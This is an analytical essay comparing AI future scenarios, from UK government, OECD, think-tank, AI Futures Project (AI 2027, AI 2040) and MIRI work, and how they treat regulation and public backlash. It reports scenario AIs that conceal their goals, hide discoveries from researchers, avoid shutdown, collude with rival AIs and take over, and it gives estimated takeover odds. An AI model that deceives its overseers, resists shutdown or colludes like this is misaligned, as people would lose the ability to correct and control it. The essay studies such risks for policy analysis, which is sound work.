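The office also tested the 2023 scenarios with members of the public. Thinks, a research company, recruited 32 people in three places, and each person attended two workshops. Facilitators told them at the start that the scenarios showed risks that could arise without new AI regulation. During the session, they repeated that leaving out new regulation made the scenarios bleak, and that better futures were still plausible.

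Participants found "AI 'Wild West'", in which criminals make heavy use of AI, somewhat plausible if the government doesn't regulate AI development well. But they described the job losses and backlash in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable, while also supporting government measures to deal with the consequences. They found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The Government Office for Science attributes this partly to the design of the scenarios, but participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before they saw them.

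Thirty-two people are too few to show how the public reads scenarios. But a facilitator reminded these participants several times that the scenarios assumed no government action, and some of their conclusions still left out that assumption. People who see a scenario in a news story or on a slide have no facilitator to remind them.

### The 2026 scenarios and the governments that act in them

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but rewrites the content. It splits job losses off from adoption, for a total of six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. Estimating the scenarios' likelihood was outside the report's scope.

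The stated exclusion now covers only "policy intervention from the UK government". The stories contain a great deal of action by everyone else.

| Scenario | Other governments | The public | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (progress slows) | Use trade controls to limit access to critical AI inputs | Opposes AI strongly enough to deter some organisations from using it | Shift their focus from better models to products and infrastructure |
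| Open Frontier (progress slows) | Western rules have little hold over leading Chinese systems | Has mixed opinions | Compete on price, with many models free to download |
| Augmented Growth (progress continues) | Allies agree on safety standards; the US steers its leading companies | Has fairly high trust in AI | Make large advances in safety after dangerous incidents |
| Transformation Economy (progress continues) | The US steers its leading companies without owning them | Holds large protests; AI is the decisive political issue | Improve safeguards, while two US firms take nearly the whole market |
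| Take-Off (progress accelerates) | The US controls access to the best systems; China nationalises its AI sector | Holds mass protests | Stop releasing models for anyone to download |

"Augmented Growth" is a new scenario that the team added to balance risks and opportunities. It is the most favourable of the five, and governments play a large part in it. After serious incidents, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" set common standards for the most capable systems, though some countries comply only in part. The UK belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so read literally, the UK government has helped to set AI safety standards in a scenario that is supposed to exclude its actions. The slip is understandable, because it is hard to describe an agreement among the UK's allies without including the UK.

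A more important assumption is in an annex, where the team lists conditions that have to hold in the scenarios with high adoption and job losses. One is that regulation, large-scale redistribution such as a universal basic income, or public backlash "hasn't prevented this course of action". The team adds that this is true of all five scenarios. The scenarios leave out the UK government's response. They can include responses by other governments and the public, but the team assumes in advance that these do not prevent the described course of events. The mass protests in "Take-Off" fail to stop the race because of this assumption, so the scenario provides no evidence about whether protests work.

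Leaving out one government's response also becomes less realistic as the harm grows. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment reaches recession levels, populist parties campaign against AI, and the British government, which depends on the same voters, adopts no new policy. Climate modellers acknowledged the same weakness in their 2026 "High" scenario. This is acceptable for a policy test, since the missing response is what officials want to design, but it makes the later years of the scenario a poor guide to what would happen.

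The guidance for users confirms that the team expects the government to act. It suggests testing plans against shocks, including the failure of policies "we expect to work", such as a system of checks agreed between government and leading laboratories.

### "Without government intervention"

One of the main findings of the 2026 set is that "AI could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This combines a claim that such harms are possible with a suggestion that government intervention would prevent them, and the two have very different levels of support.

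The claim that advanced AI could cause serious harm, and even threaten humanity's survival, has reasonable support because the scenarios are coherent and there is evidence for their main steps. Serious harm occurs even in "Open Frontier", where progress is slow. People occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid shutdown, and AI can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In "Take-Off", the leading system acquires its own goals in training, conceals them, and gains control of critical systems. In the most extreme outcome after 2030, it threatens humanity's survival. The Government Office for Science supports this scenario with research in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being modified. It adds that nobody yet has a method for ensuring that a model reliably does what its operators intend.

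One of the five scenarios includes a possible existential threat, but that does not mean a 20% chance, because the team chose the five for contrast. The 2023 report was more open about disagreement over how likely such a threat is. It recorded that many experts considered existential risk very unlikely, and that some of those consulted thought a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was implausible while others thought it was worth planning for.

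The condition, "without government intervention", has much weaker support from the scenarios. The team wrote only one version of each future, so readers can't compare the same future with and without an intervention. The condition also doesn't fit "Take-Off", the scenario that best illustrates the danger, because governments intervene heavily in it. The US government controls access to the leading systems, and the Chinese government owns the country's AI industry. Both make the race worse, much as Barnett and Scher fear a national superintelligence project would. Only the UK's intervention is missing, and by then the UK has "lost significant global influence". A British law adopted in 2029 would probably change little there. Earlier British diplomacy or safety research might change more, but the scenario doesn't include either.

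Comparing scenarios within the set provides no new evidence about how much international cooperation contributes to safety, because the team set the scores and wrote the stories to fit them. For example, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both have a capability score of 3. Global cooperation is 5 in one and 1 in the other, while the security score falls only from 5 to 4. That small difference in security reflects the team's judgement.

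A direct test would keep the technology of "Take-Off", add one specific policy, such as an agreement between the US and China to slow down training, and have experts estimate the chance of losing control with and without it. The scenarios were written so that officials could do something like this. Until they do, the finding is best read as a warning about what could happen if governments fail to contain the risks. The evidence in the annex supports that warning, but it does not show that intervention as such would be enough, and in "Take-Off" intervention makes matters worse.

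### A shared baseline inside government

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that she wants departments to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline", meaning a common reference set.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted these scenarios. It kept three, "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and dropped the two in which progress slows. It treated highly capable AI as given because it considered the important question for health care to be how the UK deploys and governs it. It then extended each scenario to test the health system under more extreme conditions.

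These are sensible choices for a stress test. But an official who sees only the health version, in which all three futures have very capable AI, could easily conclude that the government expects rapid progress. RCP8.5 gained its reputation in a similar way. The health department did put some policy back into the exercise by making the quality of governance one of its uncertainties.

### The OECD's four speeds

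In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

The scenarios illustrate each pace of progress with the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes at least half the time. By mid-2030 this is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. The 4-hour figure was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. The analysis used information up to October 2025, but by February the best models had reached about 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluator METR that the Government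 Office for Science cites. Progress may still plateau, but only at a higher level.

Hobbs and colleagues include policy in their scenarios. They list regulation and public opinion among the things that could change the pace or direction of progress, and mention a data-centre project in Chile that had to pause over its water use. They also name policy as one possible cause of each scenario. Progress could stall because current methods reach their limits, investors withdraw, public caution holds AI back, or policy stops development, deliberately or by accident. Policy could also help progress continue or speed it up.

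This makes the set useful for testing some policies but not others. A ministry can test whether its plan for retraining workers would cope with each pace of progress, since the reason for the pace hardly matters. But before testing a limit on training large models in "Progress Slows", it would have to decide why progress slowed, because the scenario might already include such a limit.

The experts' expectations have the same ambiguity. The team interviewed nine specialists, mostly in computer science and robotics, and the performance they expected in 2030 was in line with "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". None of the eight interview questions mentioned regulation. Each expert presumably had some political future in mind, but nobody recorded it, so it is unclear whether their forecasts include a government response. This matters to people who use the work to assess risk. According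 to the OECD's online summary, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

### Scenarios in which the backlash comes late

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios that include much more politics. They differ in whether AI research automates itself and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI, and each has two endings. The think tank's *The future of AI* lists "baseline assumptions" for every scenario, here meaning the premises that both endings share.

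"Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits, rests on assumptions about data, the reliability of AI agents, adoption and funding. None of them rules out new laws, and the story includes several. In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", a company develops a powerful model and hesitates to release it for download. It withholds some of the software and adds protections against misuse, a modest case of lab restraint. Civil society groups call for regulation, but European governments do nothing because they see free models as a lifeline for their public services. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protections, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

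Protests then break out in major capitals. The US, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a tenth of the compute used to train the largest public models in the story two years earlier. The laws cannot remove the copies already online. Companies that sell closed models profit from the new demand for protection, and smaller firms have to pay them.

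The other ending, "A bright winter", has no comparable crisis. The two endings differ because a very large training run disappoints in one and succeeds in the other, and the political reaction is a response to the damage. Regulation can also do harm in these scenarios. In "Big AI", deepfake scandals push the US towards restricting open models, and a few dominant companies end up with more control.

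The think tank also warns that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist the changes AI brings, and "Decentralised mayhem" takes this backlash into account. The scenario can be criticised, though, for having governments wait for a disaster before they act, since earlier warnings might have moved them.

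## AI scenarios that forecast little effective intervention

The British and OECD scenarios come without probabilities, so the political responses they describe are not predictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, does try to predict how governments and voters will respond. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues called it their best guess about superhuman AI and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. In the ending they found most plausible, a superintelligent AI kills everyone with a bioweapon, and no government stops it. Readers can therefore fairly ask whether governments and voters would behave as they do in the story.

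### What "best guess" means here

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped the draft and started over many times until they had a story they thought plausible. They first finished the "race" ending, in which the leading company presses on, and later added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race ending is therefore their forecast, while the slowdown ending describes what they thought would most likely keep humans in control. They do not recommend the slowdown as a plan.

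A best guess of this kind is the single most likely path, but that path can still be improbable. When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, only faster and more cheaply. But their individual median dates, by which each gave even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2030. Politics adds further uncertainty. If the story depends on five political turns, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they depict one of many possible futures, and they consider the events up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than those of 2027. Kokotajlo later described the work to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast", which is a fair description because it falls between a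 story and a probability estimate.

### Who responds in *AI 2027*, and when

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, that take over more and more of the company's research. All four kinds of societal response occur, most of them in 2027.

Public opposition begins early but has little effect for a year. In late 2026, as AI starts to take jobs, 10,000 people protest in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3. By then 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The White House, aware of how unpopular AI is, offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China.

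In AI 2027, no law slows down OpenBrain, the leading AI company. In February 2027 the President receives a memo with options ranging from "business-as-usual" to full nationalisation, and follows technology executives' advice to put off any major step. In July, competitors that have fallen behind call for immediate regulation of OpenBrain, but it already has the President's support. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Congress and the courts can't stop the company either, because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. China, which is losing the race, has an interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

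The US government does intervene on security. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, the White House places military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team. Employees need clearances, and by August officials are wiretapping them and tightening controls on chip exports. These measures protect American secrets but make objections less likely. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because the company fears they will become whistleblowers. OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before "deployment", but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute remains uninformed.

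In January, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public, citing its dangers, but its real reason is that it wants to use the model for research. Withholding the model speeds up the race and leaves the public with an outdated idea of what AI can do. In September, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and the safety team asks the company to shelve it. The executives are interested but decline because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

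The decisive response comes in October, after a whistleblower gives the safety researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A massive backlash follows, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. Leaders from Europe, India, Israel, Russia and China hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

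The two endings differ on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its members' fears. It brings in outside researchers, who prove that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. The President then invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Congress provides only some payments to displaced workers. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown, but neither country wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the other to comply. Superintelligence still arrives, under the control of a small committee that happens to use its power fairly well.

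In the race ending, according to the scenario's summary, OpenBrain continues at full speed. The AI performs extremely well on tests, so the government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers. People who keep opposing it lose credibility, and the AI soon has too much influence over the government for officials to shut it down.

*AI 2027* includes a good deal of societal response but forecasts that most of it will come too late or serve the race. The same protests, leak and committee precede both the race and slowdown endings, and in the slowdown ending the vote would be reversed if two members changed their minds. The scenario evidently allows that a backlash could make a difference at the last moment, though it treats the race as more plausible.

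Politics fails in the story largely because events move so fast. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, five months after OpenBrain announces AGI and two months after the public first hears of Agent-4. The authors wrote that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the five months would become 25, which would include a congressional election and give legislators who call AI their top priority time to pass something. A moderate slowdown would help much less. In August 2026 the project estimated that real progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, as Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*. If the last stages slowed in the same proportion, the five months would become about seven at most.

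### The forecast about government intervention

On the *About Us* page of the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project calls major government intervention "unlikely" before anyone builds an automated research engineer, but predicts that from April 2027 of the story onward, "major governments will consider extreme moves".

In the story, officials easily dismiss AI that only doubles or triples the pace of research as the equivalent of good personal assistants. They become alarmed in August 2027, once AI plainly does most of the research itself, which seems to be why the project ties intervention to this milestone. The forecast thus assumes that governments react mainly to capability, and that job losses, accidents or elections will not push them into a major intervention sooner. Critics have challenged this assumption, and the events of 2025 and 2026 partly test it.

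Such a test is difficult because the project doesn't define "major". In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, well before anyone has an automated engineer, which is a major intervention by any ordinary standard. The forecast is consistent with the story only if "intervention" covers only actions that restrain AI companies, or only actions by the US. Under the first reading, a modest transparency law would not refute the forecast, but a law requiring a company to stop training a model probably would. "Unlikely" also allows for some surprises, and without a percentage nobody can say how much one should count against the forecast.

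### What the tabletop exercises can show

*AI 2027* draws partly on about 25 runs of a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game about the development of AGI. The AI Futures Project has run the game more than 30 times in total. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy of the company's AI.

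Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes over their role. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

An exercise like this is useful for revealing moves that a lone author would overlook. Someone writing a story can decide that China accepts a treaty, but in a game another player has to accept it and may refuse for a reason the author never considered. The project says that the games and the writing together forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI. If experienced congressional staff repeatedly fail to slow the race from that starting position, that is some evidence that the position is difficult.

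The games provide no evidence for the forecast that governments will not intervene before the automated engineer exists, because every game starts after that point. The project chose to start in April 2027, the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction, and gave the low chance of earlier intervention as one of its reasons. To test the assumption that governments do not intervene early, players would have to start in 2025 and play through several years of elections, court cases and accidents before anyone automated research.

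The results also don't give probabilities. A dozen people who already take AGI seriously don't represent an electorate, and four hours is too short for a protest movement to organise. The runs share the same designers and the same opening, so they are more like 30 variations on one scenario than 30 independent samples. Even if the runs were independent, an outcome with a 10% chance would fail to appear in any of the 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so an outcome's absence from all of them could not rule out a probability just under 10%.

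### *AI 2040: Plan A* and its wise American government

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommendation for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest election issue in 2028. The new president proposes international cooperation in 2029, and China agrees.

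The deal begins with computer chips because frontier training needs so many of them that they are hard to hide. Owners of large data centres declare what they have bought, inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and both governments pause all new training. Companies can keep running existing models. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. From 2030, research resumes slowly and in public view. AI capability stops rising in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and cautious progress towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

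Plan A is a conditional forecast of what would follow if the US government chose well. Scott Alexander explains in the Astral Codex Ten essay that America makes only good choices, "by narrative fiat", while everyone else follows their incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. China's consent is therefore meant to be realistic. Its leaders share the American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them.

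Plan A is written as a story because its authors believe that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They apply this sensible test thoroughly to chips, inspections and Chinese motives, but not to American politics, arguably the hardest step, because they assume a wise president. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists a related complaint, that the story conflates realistic prediction with aspiration. A reader who replied to the project's announcement argued that if voters were as angry as the story supposes, candidates would compete with simple promises, and a government takeover of the AI companies would beat a complicated treaty. The project does describe a takeover, but in one of its alternative plans.

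Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In a July 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he said the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that much Chinese progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to restraint in *AI 2027* is weaker than it looked. OpenBrain's executives refuse to shelve Agent-4 because a pause could hand China the lead, but DeepCent relies on stolen American models and ideas for much of the story, so it would probably slow somewhat too.

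### How likely the authors think the default is

*AI 2040* also sketches other ways the US could respond, and five of its authors estimated how likely each is. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese consultancy, collects these figures from one of the project's supplements. The last column gives author Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, assuming the US attempts each plan from early 2029.

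| Plan | What the US does | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negotiates a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
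| D | Lets companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

In Plan B the president merges the main American laboratories into one project under presidential control, and the rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. In Plan C the leading laboratory reluctantly pauses just before it automates its research. Its competitors catch up, and the companies soon resume, promising to spend 20% of their computing power on safety. In Plan D a president promises light regulation, and superintelligence follows about a year after AI automates coding.

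A sixth sketch, Plan S, describes an indefinite worldwide halt. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less progress on safety. One author acknowledges writing the shorter sketches in less detail and leaving their endings ambiguous, so readers can't compare them with Plan A on equal terms.

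Hamamoto calls Plan D the default, and all five authors consider it the most likely of the plans, but only Thomas Larsen gives it as much as 50%. Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean put it at 30%, Ryan Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. Larsen told Axios that the world is "on track" for a scary status quo, which fits his own estimate reasonably well. The other four see the race as the most likely of several futures, but one that will probably not happen in that form. Their estimates for Plan A are lower still. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", slightly above the supplement's 3–15%, perhaps because the wording is broader.

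These figures make it possible to estimate roughly how much the danger depends on the assumption that nobody responds. Taking the midpoint of each range as the plan's probability, and leaving out Plan S and the other possibilities, the average chance of a takeover is

(9 × 28% + 11.5 × 50% + 16.5 × 55% + 15 × 60% + 37.5 × 75%) ÷ 89.5 ≈ 61%.

The estimated risk of an AI takeover is 75% under Plan D alone. Including the possible responses lowers it by about 14 percentage points, so most of the risk remains. The calculation combines five people's political odds with one person's estimates of danger, so only the approximate size of the gap is meaningful. Lifland thinks there is a 75% chance that the US will do something other than race, but he doubts that most of the alternatives would work well. He puts the chance of a takeover at 55% even after domestic regulation. His conclusion would therefore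 change a lot given evidence that regulation works better than he thinks, but only modestly given evidence that the US is likely to regulate.

The authors also disagree more about how dangerous Plan D would be than about how likely it is. Their odds for Plan D range from 25% to 50%, while their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under it, on somewhat looser assumptions, range from 10% for Kokotajlo to 55% for Greenblatt. Two people who expect the same laws and protests could still differ this widely over whether the race ends in disaster.

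### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's four scenarios

In their 2025 MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher are similarly pessimistic about the default trajectory, but they don't describe it as a dated sequence of events. The report is a research agenda that groups possible futures by how governments respond to advanced AI and lists open questions for each.

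Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios. The first two are "Light-Touch", today's hands-off approach, and "US National Project", a race led by the US government. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by attacking rival projects or threatening to. In "Off Switch and Halt", governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use them for an internationally coordinated halt. Barnett and Scher favour this last scenario and consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three.

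The scenarios resemble the AI Futures Project's plans. Light-Touch is close to Plan D, the halt is close to Plan S, and Plan B has elements of both the national project and the sabotage scenario. The similarity is only weak evidence that either group is right, because the groups are not fully independent. Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, previously did research at MIRI, and both groups belong to the same small field.

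Much stronger US government interest in AI would make Light-Touch less plausible as a forecast, but it would reassure Barnett and Scher only if it led towards a halt. *AI 2027* is less pessimistic about a national project, because in its slowdown ending the government concentrates the industry in one project and humanity survives.

The three works also differ in how much they cover the public. *AI 2027* gives dates for polls, a protest and a backlash, so readers can compare them with actual events. *Plan A* includes an election. Barnett and Scher distinguish their scenarios by what states do, so their framework is useful for comparing policies but gives little indication of whether voters or accidents would move a country from one scenario to another.

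| Response | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No law slows the leading company. The White House adds security rules and, after the leak, an oversight committee | A transparency law in 2027 changes little. A deal with China in 2029 pauses training | Very little in Light-Touch. Governments race, sabotage one another or agree to a halt in the other three |
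| Public backlash | A protest in 2026 achieves nothing. The backlash of October 2027 helps to win the vote in the slowdown ending only | AI dominates the 2028 election, and the next president proposes the deal | Does not distinguish the scenarios |
| Reactions to incidents | The theft of Agent-2 leads to tighter security. The leaked memo leads to subpoenas and government oversight | Alarming incidents convince the US government that it is losing control | Do not distinguish the scenarios |
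| Lab restraint | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 to speed up its own research, and shuts down Agent-4 only in the slowdown ending | Companies work under a shared limit on capability. In Plan C, one laboratory's voluntary pause soon ends | Companies decide for themselves in Light-Touch. Governments impose restraint in the halt |

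## The case that the public and institutions will react, and the replies

Several critics complain that in *AI 2027* and similar accounts, AI changes quickly while the rest of the world hardly changes. Some say these accounts leave out protest and political conflict, while others say they leave out better defences, bad luck, or how slowly hospitals and companies adopt new technology. The replies also vary, because each omission would distort a scenario in a different way.

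### A slide without resistance

The broadest version of the complaint concerns gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace people as workers, officials, artists and companions until economies, states and cultures no longer need people and stop serving them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related path in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights accumulate until society collapses.

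In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, job losses make companies richer, and they use the money to win policies that eliminate more jobs. Jedlička wants scenarios to also include feedback that limits the danger, such as job losses that lead to strikes. His plainest example of the omission is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI keeps improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity, or runaway progress. They state that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" other than limited resources. It is therefore an openly labelled conditional forecast, and it does not estimate how likely such undisturbed progress is.

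Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect events. The first is interpretation, meaning that people respond to what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing will withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Similarly, voters who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may turn against AI.

Beliefs gain political force once people organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. But he also expects countermobilisation, in which people whose living depends on AI could join its investors in an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend the industry.

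Institutions' early decisions can also lock a technology in, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railways over the width of their tracks. Today's choices about training data, or about whether to publish models, may be just as hard to reverse. AI is also unlikely to spread at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and habits of government. When AI systems watch or direct people, some may feel what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Others may grow attached to AI companions and take their side.

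Lock-in, attachment and the loyalist bloc could all protect the AI industry instead of restraining it, and Jedlička gives no probabilities for any of them. His historical cases show that people resist disruptive technology, but not that they succeed. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a government may suppress unrest and come out stronger, and that a gradual scenario could unfold as described for a long time before any revolt.

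His most useful idea is the "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. People can act before the technology arrives, so a prediction of runaway AI could be self-defeating.

### Why resistance might lose its force

Jedlička is a little unfair in saying that these accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, and they give reasons for answering "Not necessarily".

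In their view, people influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which limits how badly it can treat the population. If AI produces most of the income, the government can live on taxes from AI profits, much as some oil states live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. It could also build automated forces that obey orders human police officers might refuse, and use AI surveillance to break up protests before they grow. Strikes would lose their force once employers could replace strikers with software.

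Some remedies might weaken people further. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living when it no longer needed their work. A country that limits AI may also fall behind competitors that don't, and the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

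Voting is the weakest part of this argument. Pensioners can't strike, and many pay little income tax, yet political parties court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state can evidently need its people's labour less without ignoring their votes straight away. For the argument to hold, elections would also have to lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could happen if politicians came to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, while AI companies used their growing wealth to shape public opinion. This is plausible, but it would take time, and voters would keep a good deal of power in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it is "currently possible to intervene".

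Their dispute with Jedlička is therefore largely about whether anger at AI will peak before governments and employers stop needing people. Anger could change a great deal before then but may achieve little afterwards.

### Defences that improve along with the attacker

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, makes an objection that is more about technology than politics. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he writes that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, scientists cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a civilisation capable of this could also protect itself against the bioweapons that kill nearly everyone in mid-2030.

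He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population with no immunity. These measures would cut that number to 15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. This result depends heavily on the tests, which might miss the weapons in *AI 2027* because they spread silently. Without working tests, the reduction would be only sixfold, and the disease would keep spreading, with each person infecting 2.5 others. Buterin therefore wants sensors that can detect genetic sequences nobody has seen before. He adds that the defence need not be perfect, since a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

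Buterin says such defences work only if local authorities that the leading AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack every defence at once, and it does not persuade people that they have nothing to fear. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because programmers with excellent AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He proposes that people use a personal AI that is loyal to them to protect against manipulation.

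The AI Futures Project answered a similar argument from other critics in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, writing that if the defender's AI is misaligned as well, "then there is no defense". In the project's story, the American and Chinese AIs are supposed to protect their countries from each other, but the two AIs make a deal. The project concedes that defence might work if some AIs were trustworthy, but worries that none would be without a concerted effort.

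The speed of events in *AI 2027* is a second difficulty for Buterin. Only five months separate AGI from superintelligence, so a defender five months behind would have AI that had only just reached the human level to use against a superintelligence. Fitting air filters in millions of buildings would also take time. Buterin agrees that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline, and that defence is hopeless when one actor gets far ahead. He still supports slowing down superintelligence. His objection is good against the claim that a hostile AI would win easily in any world, but much weaker against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where one company pulls away from the rest.

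### Shocks and delays

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 review that gives only its author's opinion, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story one plausible step at a time. Construction projects planned this way usually finish late, because each step will probably go well but at least one usually doesn't. The reviewer mentions tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal, and drastic new laws as possible setbacks. Lucky surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, are also possible, but the reviewer thinks they can't speed up progress as much as some setbacks can slow it.

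Suppose, for illustration, that five shocks each have an independent 15% chance of happening, and each would delay superintelligence by a year. The chance that none happens is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, and the chance of exactly one is about 39%, so no delay is the most likely single outcome. But at least one shock happens in 56% of cases, so the median delay is one year. The reviewer sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. In its most likely story, people lose control at the end of 2027, but the reviewer puts the median at around 2030 or 2031.

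Scenarios are hard to fix by adding shocks. A war over Taiwan, for example, would make the story as messy as real history but also less likely, because that particular war will probably not happen. Publishing a range of dates beside the story, as the AI Futures Project does, is a better solution.

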